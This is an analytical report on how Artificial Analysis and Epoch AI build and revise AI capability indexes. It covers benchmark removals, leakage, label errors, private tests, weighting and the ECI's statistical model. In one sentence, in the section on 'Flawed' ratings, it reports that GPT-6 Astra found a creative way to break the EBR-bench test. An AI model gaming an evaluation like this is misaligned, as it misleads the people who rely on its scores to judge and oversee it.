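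In the same release, the company replaced two other evaluations with newer versions. τ²-Bench simulates a technical-support conversation in which an AI model plays the customer, and its successor moves to banking. Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes corrections by Buchanan and colleagues, so adopting it brought repaired tasks into the index, although the company emphasized their difficulty and realism more than the repairs.

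Artificial Analysis kept GPQA Diamond in its index until September. It still called the benchmark "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation" when removing it, so its objection was to the benchmark's difficulty, not its quality. The company had held back changes for months to keep the index stable while developers released major models, then decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5. The announcement included scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both only days old, so the company knew how the newest models performed on the revised index before publishing it.

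Between January and October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed or changed all ten evaluations in version 4.0 of its index, seven of which had been kept from the previous version and three of which were new. It removed five outright, replaced four with new versions or successors, and upgraded AA-Omniscience to version 1.1. The four replaced evaluations include τ²-Bench Telecom, although its successor was itself replaced by a different benchmark.

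### Repairs

Artificial Analysis has usually responded to faulty grading by correcting it and rescoring the models. In version 4.0, it cut a few tasks from Terminal-Bench Hard because they depended on outside software that no longer worked as the original data set required, leaving 44 tasks. Two of these, "swe-bench-astropy-1" and "swe-bench-astropy-2", appear from their names to come from SWE-bench. If so, the index included a little of SWE-bench's public material without listing SWE-bench among its evaluations, which shows that removing a benchmark from the list does not necessarily remove all its questions.

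Version 4.1.1 consisted almost entirely of repairs. According to Artificial Analysis, the old grader for τ³-Banking misgraded conversations in which a model ran into trouble and then recovered. The company adopted a corrected version from Sierra, the benchmark's developer. It also replaced the AI models that judged answers to three other evaluations, one of which had used GPT-4o from August 2024. It chose the new judge for its agreement with human graders. The corrections to AA-LCR and SciCode followed a month later. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics problems, after the benchmark's creators improved its grading.

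In October, the company dropped three benchmarks from the index that it had recently repaired. It had given Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, a new judge in August, and had corrected SciCode and AA-LCR in September. The company had been planning version 5 for months, so it may have repaired tests that it already intended to drop, which would have kept the index accurate in the meantime.

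Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a version of the same benchmark. Its *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as "refined and updated", with 1,000 questions. That wording could mean that the makers removed faulty questions, easy questions or both. If a replacement is both cleaner and harder, index builders cannot tell from the change in scores how much each difference contributed.

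### Private tests and changes of weight

Artificial Analysis has treated leakage as a general risk to prevent and has not declared that any particular benchmark leaked. Its main measure has been to move weight from public tests to private ones. The next table shows each evaluation's percentage of the index in four versions, with a dash where the evaluation was not included. The last row gives the total for evaluations whose questions or answers are private.

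| Evaluation | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 (September) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| τ³-Banking | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| SciCode | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
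| AA-Briefcase | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15 |
| *Private questions or answers* | *18* | *40* | *45* | *60* |

The company published the 40% and 45% figures itself. The 18% is the sum of the weights for CritPt and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The 60% is based on the assumption that both tests stayed private in version 5.0. It also includes FrontierCode 2.0, a private test in which models must change real software projects in ways a maintainer would accept.

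Two public evaluations lost at least half their weight before they left the index. Between June and September, τ³-Banking fell from 14% to 5% and GDPval-AA fell from 20% to 10%. Artificial Analysis did not report a fault in either that would explain the cut. It did state a general aim of making the index harder to game, and raising the private share meant taking weight from public tests. But this does not explain every change, because SciCode, which was also public, rose from 8% to 10%.

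Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA later that month, partly with the same aim. The new benchmark tests whether models can complete tasks that span several business applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer records. Artificial Analysis runs it on 657 tasks that Zapier, which created the benchmark, has not published. In announcing the change, Artificial Analysis listed three aims: more realistic work, more private test sets and less saturation. This is the closest it has come to removing a benchmark because of leakage, but it presented the private test set as an advantage of the new evaluation and did not claim that answers to the old one had leaked.

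Benchmarks described as "private" also differ in how much is secret. For CritPt, only the solutions are secret, so a developer could collect the questions and have experts write answers, although that would be expensive for research-level physics. Whenever Artificial Analysis tests a commercial model through its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, so the protection depends partly on the developer not keeping and using them.

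A benchmark's weight can also depend on how its results are converted to a score. AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, gives each model an Elo rating, which rises when the model's work beats that of other models in direct comparisons. Elo ratings have no ceiling, so Artificial Analysis sets one. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides the result by 2,000 and limits it to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 therefore counts as 25%, and one of 2,500 or more as 100%. The company reserves the right to change these numbers as models improve, so it could prevent saturation by raising the ceiling without changing the tasks.

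Evaluations that were not in the index in any form four months earlier make up 55% of version 5.0 by weight, and new versions of older evaluations make up the other 45%. June and October scores therefore come from largely different tests.

### Epoch AI's inclusion policy

Epoch AI writes in its *FAQ* that it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It describes these four qualities as a general principle and attaches no numbers to them. None of them concerns the accuracy of the answer key or the secrecy of the questions. Wide use may even make leakage more likely, because people discuss widely used benchmarks more online and developers have more reason to train for them.

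Epoch AI has separate criteria for benchmarks that outside organisations run. It prioritises those that are "rigorously evaluated", capture valuable real-world tasks and would be too expensive for it to run itself. Rigour is the closest Epoch AI comes to a standard of soundness, but it does not define the term.

Epoch AI openly relaxes the third of its four criteria. It added older benchmarks, with scores from developers' own reports, because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. That is a good reason to keep a saturated benchmark such as GSM8K in an IRT index, where it has little influence on the top models' scores. In a weighted average it would take weight from harder tests, which explains much of the difference between the two organisations' approaches.

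The argument does not extend to leaked or faulty benchmarks, whose scores for recent models may carry the wrong information. As of 21 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards and uses developers' scores for the other 14. Those 14 include five of the six benchmarks that Hugging Face discarded in 2024, all but TruthfulQA. Two of the five are GSM8K, which Hugging Face considered contaminated, and MMLU, which it criticised for errors.

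The two organisations have handled the same material very differently.

| Material | Artificial Analysis | ECI list of 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH problems | Removed MATH-500 in August 2025 | Includes MATH Level 5 |
| MMLU | Removed MMLU-Pro in January 2026 | Includes the original MMLU |
| GPQA Diamond | Removed in September 2026 as saturated | Includes it |
| Terminal-Bench | Version 2.1 from June 2026, version 4.0 from September | Includes version 2.0 |
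| Humanity's Last Exam | Replaced by HLE-Diamond in October 2026 | Includes the original |
| SWE-bench Verified | Not in the index since at least version 3.0 | Includes it |

The entry for Terminal-Bench stands out because version 2.0 has the defective tasks, and Artificial Analysis had been using the repaired version since June. The scores in the ECI come from an external leaderboard, so Epoch AI could switch only once enough models had results on the new version.

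Epoch AI included MATH Level 5 in the ECI even though it has warned of possible leakage. In the notes to its benchmark database, it says that many models have trained on mathematical material that may overlap with the benchmark, which could inflate their scores, and that the benchmark is approaching saturation. Its leakage warning is about how people should read the results, not whether the index should use them.

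Epoch AI also tries to keep its own benchmarks from leaking. Visitors to its records of model responses must pass a check that blocks automated programs, which reduces the risk that the questions end up in training data. For FrontierMath, it shows responses only to the ten questions that are already public.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which leads its index, the ECI, to overestimate some models. A later version of its FAQ adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to be optimised this way more aggressively than others. Epoch AI concludes that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models may be larger than the index shows, but it does not adjust the scores for this.

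Epoch AI deals better with the related risk that developers publish only their best results. It runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which report low scores as well as high ones. This does not help against leakage, because a model that has memorised the answers will score well no matter who runs the test.

### How Epoch AI adjusts for faults

Epoch AI has a rule that corrects for label flaws without removing anything. When it knows a benchmark's error rate, it rescales the scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. For the first version of FrontierMath, it uses an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. On Tiers 1–3, this would raise GPT-5's score from 27% to 47%.

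The rescaling assumes that no model can receive credit for a faulty problem, so it overstates strong models' scores if some of those problems had correct answers after all. Epoch AI limits this error by using only the score from the corrected second version when a model has taken both. The old version is still useful for models that nobody has retested.

This rule would be harder to apply to SWE-bench Verified, because Epoch AI's earlier estimate of its error rate is far below the rate that OpenAI's audit implies, and the adjustment would differ considerably depending on which is used. Rescaling would also raise the scores of models that passed faulty tasks by remembering the answers, so correcting for label flaws can make the effect of leakage worse.

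The ECI's statistical model also down-weights noisy benchmarks automatically. In the current version, which Epoch AI describes in its methodology, the model estimates each benchmark's noise from how far actual scores differ from predicted scores. A benchmark's influence is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its noise. If two benchmarks have the same slope, and typical errors around the midpoint are 10 points on one and 20 on the other, the second has about a quarter of the first one's influence on the score of an AI model in that range.

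Down-weighting by noise works reasonably well against leakage that reaches only a few models, because their unexpectedly high scores count as noise. It works poorly when most recent models have seen the answers, because their scores rise together and the statistical model can fit the rise by treating the benchmark as easier or its slope as steeper, with no increase in noise. It also penalises some sound benchmarks, since a test of an unusual skill will agree less with the others and lose influence even if its questions are secret and its answers are correct.

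Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new version as a way to get better-founded estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. The stated purpose was not to handle faulty benchmarks, although the separate noise levels do affect how the index handles them.

### Whether a "Flawed" rating removes a benchmark from the ECI

Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on 3 September 2026 but did not remove it from the ECI, at least at first. The benchmark was still on the list of included benchmarks on 21 September. That list is unlikely to have been out of date, since Epoch AI generates it from the same settings it uses to calculate the index.

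It is unclear whether the benchmark is still included. Epoch AI has since moved to the new statistical model, and its description of that model doesn't list the benchmarks or include a rule that refers to the ratings. Its overview of the index gives a total of 41 benchmarks, 18 fewer than the September list. Some benchmarks may no longer be in the index, or the overview may use an older count.

There would be some justification for keeping SWE-bench Verified, which has results for many models and is one of the few software tests that Epoch AI runs under its own controlled conditions. But someone who reads only the ECI, without looking up the benchmark and seeing the warning, will not know that a benchmark with that rating may have contributed to the score.

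Newer tests can become suspect too. Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, in July 2026, and it was in the ECI by September. In October, when the benchmark was about three months old, Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" it. This suggests that index builders who replace old tests with new ones still need a rule about faulty ones.

### Stated reasons and missing thresholds

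Artificial Analysis removed or replaced 14 evaluations between January and October 2026. The following table sorts them by stated reason.

| Stated reason | Number | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, according to the company | 2 | IFBench, GPQA Diamond |
| Saturation, according to press reports | 3 | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
| A harder replacement with sounder tasks or checks | 3 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
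| A broader replacement with a private test set | 1 | τ³-Banking |
| None in the changelog | 5 | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, SciCode, GDPval-AA, AA-LCR |

Nine of the 14 cases have a reported reason. Saturation was the reason in five of them, and difficulty played a part in three more. Leakage was not the stated reason in any case. Label flaws were at most a secondary consideration in three, where the company praised the replacement for its more robust tasks or better checks. The five unexplained cases could change these proportions, and three of them involve evaluations that had needed repairs shortly before.

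Index builders have still responded to leakage and errors. Artificial Analysis more than doubled the weight of private tests within three months, and Epoch AI rescaled its own flagship benchmark after finding errors in it. Both organisations changed the weighting or calculation of scores more readily than they declared a benchmark unfit.

One academic index comes closer to excluding benchmarks directly for leakage. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the prices customers pay for AI services, adjusted for model quality. It measures quality by estimating each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method similar to the ECI's. In a preregistered audit, Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination and recalculated the index. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated rate at which prices fell changed substantially. Zhu used the exclusion to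 test his results, whereas a company that removes a benchmark usually publishes only the new version.

The published methodologies of Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI set no numerical threshold for excluding a benchmark, whether for saturation, the share of wrong answers or evidence of leakage. Epoch AI does have a numerical rule for models, which enter the ECI only if at least four of their scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. A builder could apply a similar rule to benchmarks and, for instance, stop using one for the frontier once the five best models all score above 90% on it.

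Without a published threshold for saturation, outsiders cannot tell whether a builder treats similar benchmarks alike. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench for saturation in June 2026 but kept GPQA Diamond for another 11 weeks before removing it for the same reason. The delay may have been justified, for example if the gap between the leading models was still larger on GPQA Diamond.

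## What happens to an index's numbers when a benchmark is removed or given less weight?

When a builder removes a benchmark from a weighted average, anyone with the scores can calculate the change by hand. In an IRT index such as the ECI, the builder has to re-estimate the ability of every AI model and the parameters of every remaining benchmark. The change in each model's score then depends on how much the benchmark influenced that model's estimate and on the two anchor models that set the scale.

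### A weighted average with invented numbers

In this invented example, an index gives equal weight to four benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100. Over a year, the best score rises by 15 points on each of three sound benchmarks and by 40 on the fourth, whose answers have leaked. The index rises by 21.25 points. Giving the leaked benchmark half the weight of each of the others reduces the rise to 18.6 points, and removing it reduces the rise to 15.

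Suppose instead that the fourth benchmark has many wrong answers in its key but has not leaked, so the best score on it rises by only 2 points. Removing it or giving it less weight now increases the index's growth.

| Fourth benchmark | Its gain | Index growth, equal weights | Index growth, half weight | Index growth, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 40 | 21.25 | 18.6 | 15 |
| Mislabelled | 2 | 11.75 | 13.1 | 15 |

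Removing a benchmark changes the index's growth by the benchmark's weight multiplied by the difference between the average gain on the other benchmarks and its own gain. For the leaked benchmark, that is 25% of (15 − 40), or −6.25 points. A smaller weight makes this effect smaller. At the 5% weight that Artificial Analysis gives AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark with the same 40-point gain would add only 1.25 points to a year's growth, and at the 15% weight of FrontierCode 2.0, it would add 3.75.

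"Half weight" can mean two things. In the table, the leaked benchmark counts half as much as each of the others, so its share of the total falls from 25% to 14.3%. If the builder instead halves the share, to 12.5%, growth is 18.1 points. The difference is small here, but builders who announce a reduced weight should say which they mean.

Faults that push an index in opposite directions can partly cancel out. An index with the three sound benchmarks, the leaked one and the mislabelled one grows by 17.4 points, compared with 15 for the sound benchmarks alone. Removing only the leaked benchmark lowers growth to 11.75, and removing only the mislabelled one raises it to 21.25. Both results are further from 15 than the original 17.4.

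The arithmetic is the same whether or not the benchmark is faulty. If models had really improved by 40 points at some skill, removing the sound benchmark that measured it would also lower the index's growth by 6.25 points. So a drop in growth after a removal is not evidence that the benchmark was inflated.

Replacing a benchmark can also move growth from one period to another, even if both the old and new benchmarks are sound. For example, suppose the best scores on an easy benchmark in three successive years are 50, 90 and 95, while the same models score 0, 5 and 35 on a hard one. At a weight of 10%, the easy benchmark adds 4 points to the index in the first interval and 0.5 in the second, while the hard one adds 0.5 and then 3. If the rest of the index contributes 10 points in each interval, growth slows from 14 to 10.5 points with the easy benchmark and speeds up from 10.5 to 13 with the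 hard one.

### Breaks between index versions

Removing benchmarks changes an index's level as well as its growth. When Artificial Analysis replaced three evaluations that press reports described as saturated, the top score fell from 73 to 50. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 50 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the drop as a recalibration to leave room for improvement. A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would show the top score falling 23 points, even though no model had become less capable.

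Claude Opus 5's score had a similar break later in the year. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 63 points in August, on version 4.1.1, and 51 in September, on version 4.3. The leaders on version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53, two points ahead of Claude Opus 5. Someone who compared that 53 with the August score of 63 would wrongly conclude that the frontier had fallen by ten points in a month.

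The gaps between models change too. On version 4.2, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months before it. On version 4.3, published later the same month, the lead was 6 points. Artificial Analysis publishes whole numbers, so the lead may have widened by somewhat more or less than 2 points. The move to Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably explains part of the change. GPT-6 Astra scores 59.1% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9%, which at a weight of 10% adds 1.9 points to the lead. Changing evaluations with a combined weight of 15% made OpenAI's progress over the same two months look noticeably faster.

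To measure growth across a break, the builder therefore has to score the old models again on the new version. Artificial Analysis can do this because it runs the evaluations itself, as long as developers still offer the older models. Outsiders who have collected scores over time have to collect them again. Raschka, whose website lists AI models with their index scores, records the date of each data pull and checks the index version before updating a score, because a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

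Converting old scores is a poor substitute for rescoring the models. If the leader scores 73 on the old version and 50 on the new one, an analyst could subtract 23 from every old score or multiply every old score by 50/73. An older model with 40 points would get 17 by subtraction and 27 by multiplication, putting it 33 or 23 points behind the leader. Only a new test run can determine which estimate is closer, and the answer will differ from model to model.

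Some breaks come from changing the conversion formula while the tasks stay the same. Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings by 2,000. In September, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 85 Elo points, and at a weight of 15% a lead of that size adds 0.64 index points. If the company divided by 3,000 to make room for stronger models, the same lead would add 0.43. To keep contributions stable, it freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. But it reset the Elo scale of GDPval-AA in June and adjusted the scales of GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase in September.

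### Epoch AI's formula

For the ECI, Epoch AI calculates the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, with its midpoint where capability equals difficulty. The formula can be inverted to calculate capability from a score. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, so a score of 90% corresponds to an ECI of about 156 on ARC-AGI and about 173 on WeirdML.

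Actual scores scatter around the expected ones. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which suits scores because it only covers values between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise, written σ, which is the typical gap between actual and expected scores when the expected score is 50%. For any other expected score, written μ, the typical gap is:

2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

If σ is 10 percentage points, the typical gap between a model's actual and expected scores is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. The gap has to shrink near 0% and 100% because scores cannot go past those limits. For example, a model expected to score 99% can exceed that by at most one point.

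Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the average of the range for its capability. The method assumes almost nothing in advance about capability and difficulty, and it does not use a model's release date, developer or computing power. It does assume that slopes and noise levels are broadly similar across benchmarks, so the estimated noise of a benchmark with few scores stays close to the typical value until more data arrive.

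### How much one benchmark counts

The formulas allow a rough estimate of how much a benchmark influences one model's ECI. The first step is to calculate how much the expected score, μ, rises when capability rises by one ECI point, which is slope × μ(1 − μ). At the midpoint, the rise is 5.25 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML.

The next step runs the other way, from an error in the score to an error in capability. Dividing the typical gap in the score by the movement per ECI point gives a typical error in the implied capability of 2σ / (slope × √(μ(1 − μ))). When analysts combine several measurements of the same quantity, they get the most precise result by weighting each one by the inverse of its squared error. So the influence of a benchmark on a model's estimate is approximately:

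slope² × μ(1 − μ) / (4σ²)

A benchmark counts for more when its curve is steep, its noise is low, and the model's expected score is near 50%. The table shows the formula's results for the two benchmarks, assuming noise of 10 percentage points for both. Their actual noise levels may differ.

| Expected score | Influence compared with the midpoint | Typical error in implied ECI, ARC-AGI | Typical error in implied ECI, WeirdML |
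|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 75% | 75% | 2.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 90% | 36% | 3.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 95% | 19% | 4.4 points | 11.5 points |
| 99% | 4% | 9.6 points | 25.1 points |

For a model whose ability matches the two benchmarks' shared difficulty, and assuming equal noise, ARC-AGI has (0.21 / 0.08)², or about 6.9 times, the influence of WeirdML. If that model had taken only these two tests, ARC-AGI would determine 87% of its estimate. The advantage disappears for stronger models because a steep curve saturates sooner. By the formula, the two benchmarks have equal influence at an ECI of about 163, close to the score of Claude Fable 5, and at 170 WeirdML has almost three times the influence of ARC-AGI. Removing ARC-AGI would therefore matter a great deal for models from 2025 and much less for the newest ones.

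The formula is accurate in the middle of the range but underestimates influence near the ceiling. A calculation with the full beta distribution, again with a noise of 10 points, gives a benchmark 27% of its midpoint influence at an expected score of 95% and 17% at 99%. The formula gives 19% and 4%. A benchmark therefore loses influence as it saturates, but keeps some of it.

How quickly a benchmark becomes less informative as scores approach 0% or 100% depends on the assumption about noise. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Epoch AI's curve but assumes that the noise is equally large at every score. On that assumption, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. With noise that shrinks towards the ends, as in Epoch AI's current method, the margin at 95% would be about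 1.7 points. The post acknowledges that scores scatter less at the ends of the curve than in the middle.

Ho and colleagues originally fitted the index by minimising squared errors, which treats a five-point error as equally serious at every score level. A benchmark at an expected score of 95% then had less than 4% of the influence it had at its midpoint. Epoch AI's Bayesian version, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026, raises that to at least 19%. Nearly saturated benchmarks now count for more, so removing one may change the leaders' scores more than before. The switch itself is also a version break, even for models with no new results.

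The ECI does not account for how many questions a benchmark has. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. The current version might estimate slightly more noise in each half, but this would offset only part of the increase. Related tests can therefore have more combined influence than either seems to have alone. In September 2026, Epoch AI's list included both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both tiers of FrontierMath. Removing only one of a pair leaves any fault they share in the index.

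A builder can also set each benchmark's influence by hand. Ho and colleagues suggest giving more weight to benchmarks that a user finds more reliable. Raising a benchmark's assumed noise by a factor of 1.41, for instance from 10 points to 14.1, halves its influence. The effect is then similar to changing a weight in a weighted average. Suppose that three sound benchmarks each imply an ECI of 150 for a new model, a leaked one implies 158, and all four have equal influence. The estimate is about 152. It falls to 151.1 if the builder halves the leaked benchmark's influence, and to 150 if the builder removes it. This example holds difficulties and slopes fixed, but a real refit would change them.

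### Leaks that the fit can and cannot absorb

If a leak raises every model's result on one benchmark by the equivalent of five ECI points, the fit lowers that benchmark's estimated difficulty by five points. Its predictions then match the scores as well as before, and no model's estimated capability changes. Removing the benchmark would barely change the index, but the estimates would be slightly less certain.

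A leak that grows with release date has a different effect. Suppose only the newer models saw the answers, which again adds the equivalent of five ECI points to their performance. A lower difficulty would fit the newer models but not the older ones, and the method cannot set a separate difficulty for each group because it does not use release dates. The outcome depends on the other bridging benchmarks.

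If the leaked benchmark is the only bridge between the old and new models, the new models all end up five points too high. The error doesn't show up in the other scores, because the benchmarks that only new models have taken would fit just as well if their difficulties were also five points higher. Removing the leaked benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because the old and new models would then have no common scale. If there are also sound bridges, the error shrinks to roughly five points times the leaked benchmark's share of the total influence.

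Part of the leak may also raise the benchmark's estimated slope. Newer models are usually more capable, so if the leak inflates their scores, the benchmark looks steeper than it is. If its true slope is 0.10 and the leak adds two ECI points' worth of score for every ten points of capability, the estimated slope is 0.12. The steeper slope protects the capability estimates from this part of the leak, because the fit then predicts the higher scores. But influence depends on the square of the slope, so the benchmark's influence rises by 44%, and any leakage that doesn't follow this steady pattern distorts the index more.

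Epoch AI automatically gives noisy benchmarks less weight, but this helps only when a leak affects some models more than others. In an invented example, ten models of similar capability all have expected scores near 50% on a benchmark with 5 points of noise, and a leak adds 20 points to the score of each model that saw the answers.

| Models that saw the answers | Noise that the fit would find | Influence that remains |
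|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 points | 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 9.4 points | 28% |
| 5 of 10 | 11.2 points | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 9.4 points | 28% |
| All 10 | 5.0 points | 100% |

The discount is largest when half of the models have seen the answers and disappears when all of them have.

Widespread leakage could even lower the influence of a clean benchmark. Suppose recent models had been trained on the answers to most of their tests, but one test stayed secret. They would do worse on the secret test than their other results predict. The fit would assign the secret test more noise or a shallow slope, and either would reduce its influence. The method cannot determine which benchmarks are right when they disagree, so it gives more weight to the majority.

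### Why label flaws behave differently from saturation

A sound benchmark loses influence as it saturates, but wrong answer labels may prevent a benchmark from ever saturating. The faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would cap scores at roughly 84%, so even a perfect model would appear to be only partway up the curve. At 84%, a benchmark still has 54% of its maximum influence. On a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, that score implies a capability only 7.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however strong the model is.

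When a benchmark's scores conflict with the rest of the data, the fit can reduce the conflict by estimating a higher difficulty, a shallower slope or noisier scores for that benchmark. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, proposes adding a ceiling for each benchmark so that saturation is not treated as "extreme difficulty". Epoch AI's rescaling for known error rates does much the same, but only for benchmarks whose error rates have been measured.

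Dropping a sound but saturated test should hardly change the leaders' scores, because the test had little influence over them. Dropping a test with an uncorrected ceiling should raise their scores, because the test was lowering them. If the builder measures the error rate and rescales, the second kind of test becomes an ordinary saturated one.

### Other scores that move after a removal

Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly, so removing a benchmark can change the score of a model that never took it. The removal changes the estimated capabilities of the models that did take it, which changes the estimated difficulty of the remaining benchmarks, including those the first model took. Epoch AI notes that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results.

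Two editions of the ECI show shifts of this size. In an early edition with 39 benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scored 136.5 and o3, at its high setting, scored 144.3. In Epoch AI's later data, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and o3 scored 147.1. These changes do not measure the effect of any one benchmark, because the later edition includes more results and scores models differently. It gives each model a single score based on its best result on each benchmark, while the early edition scored every setting separately.

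Removing a benchmark can also exclude a model from the index. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so one with exactly four drops out if the builder removes any of those benchmarks. If that model had set a record, the frontier line loses a point. Correcting a benchmark's errors can have the same effect. A score of 55% on the first version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 becomes 96% after Epoch AI's adjustment for errors, so it no longer counts towards the four.

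Many models are probably close to this limit. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilt the ECI with a larger set of benchmarks, and the average test-taker in its data had about six scores. The same data include a group of old question-answering tests, most of them nearly saturated, that nobody had run on any model released after mid-2024. Removing those tests would not directly affect the frontier, but it would leave older models with fewer scores and less certain positions, which would weaken any comparison of growth before and after 2024.

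### The fixed anchors

Epoch AI first estimates capabilities on a raw scale with no natural units. Ho and colleagues explain that the predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty doubled and every slope halved, or if all capabilities and difficulties rose by the same amount. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, stretching and shifting it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

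Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 413 days later, on 7 August 2025. The index's scaling convention fixes the gap between these two models at 20 points, so growth between their releases is always about 17.7 points a year, whichever benchmarks the builder removes and even if all the remaining ones were leaked. Finding the same rate each time in a leave-one-benchmark-out test is therefore not evidence that the trend is robust.

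Removing a benchmark can change the scores of models outside that interval or between the anchors. In the next invented example, an older model has a raw capability of 0.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.0, GPT-5 has 2.0 and a newer model has 2.5. A leak then adds 0.25 raw units, either to both GPT-5 and the newer model or to the newer model alone.

| Model | ECI without the leaked benchmark | ECI if GPT-5 and the newer model saw the answers | ECI if only the newer model saw them |
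|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 126 | 126.8 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Newer model | 160 | 158 | 165 |

If only the newer model saw the answers, removing the benchmark lowers its lead over GPT-5 from 15 points to 10. If GPT-5 saw them too, removing the benchmark raises the lead from 8 points to 10. In that case, the leak had widened the raw gap between the anchors, so each raw unit converted to fewer ECI points and the newer model's lead shrank. An analyst who expects dropping a leaked benchmark to slow measured growth could take this result as proof that the benchmark was sound.

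Errors in an anchor model's estimated capability therefore affect every other model's score. If a benchmark overstated only GPT-5's capability, correcting it would leave GPT-5 at 150 and raise the scores of stronger models. Epoch AI publishes no uncertainty for the anchors, and each other model's interval describes its position relative to them, so uncertainty about the gap between the anchors appears in the other models' scores and grows with their distance from the anchors.

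The relative change in an index's slope does not depend on the size of its points. On the raw scale used by Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the spring of 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points and the two rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. On both scales, the frontier rose about 1.95 times as fast after the spring of 2024 as before.

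A fair comparison between an index with and without a benchmark should therefore use ratios. In the invented example where GPT-5 also saw the answers, growth after GPT-5 is 40% of the growth between the anchors when the index includes the leaked benchmark and 50% when it doesn't. The change correctly shows that the leak exaggerated earlier progress relative to later progress. A statement such as "growth fell from 14 points a year to 13 without this benchmark" is harder to interpret, because removing the benchmark may have changed the raw gap between the anchors, and so the size of a point.

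With different anchors, the scale would still hide a removal's effect on growth between the two anchor models. An analyst who anchored the scale to two models from 2023 could see how a removal affected growth between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but not growth between the two 2023 models. When the index was new, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a rough plan to keep the reference points at 130 and 150 as Epoch AI added benchmarks, and to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks and see how the scale would change. Epoch AI's FAQ says that it may revisit the two reference points.

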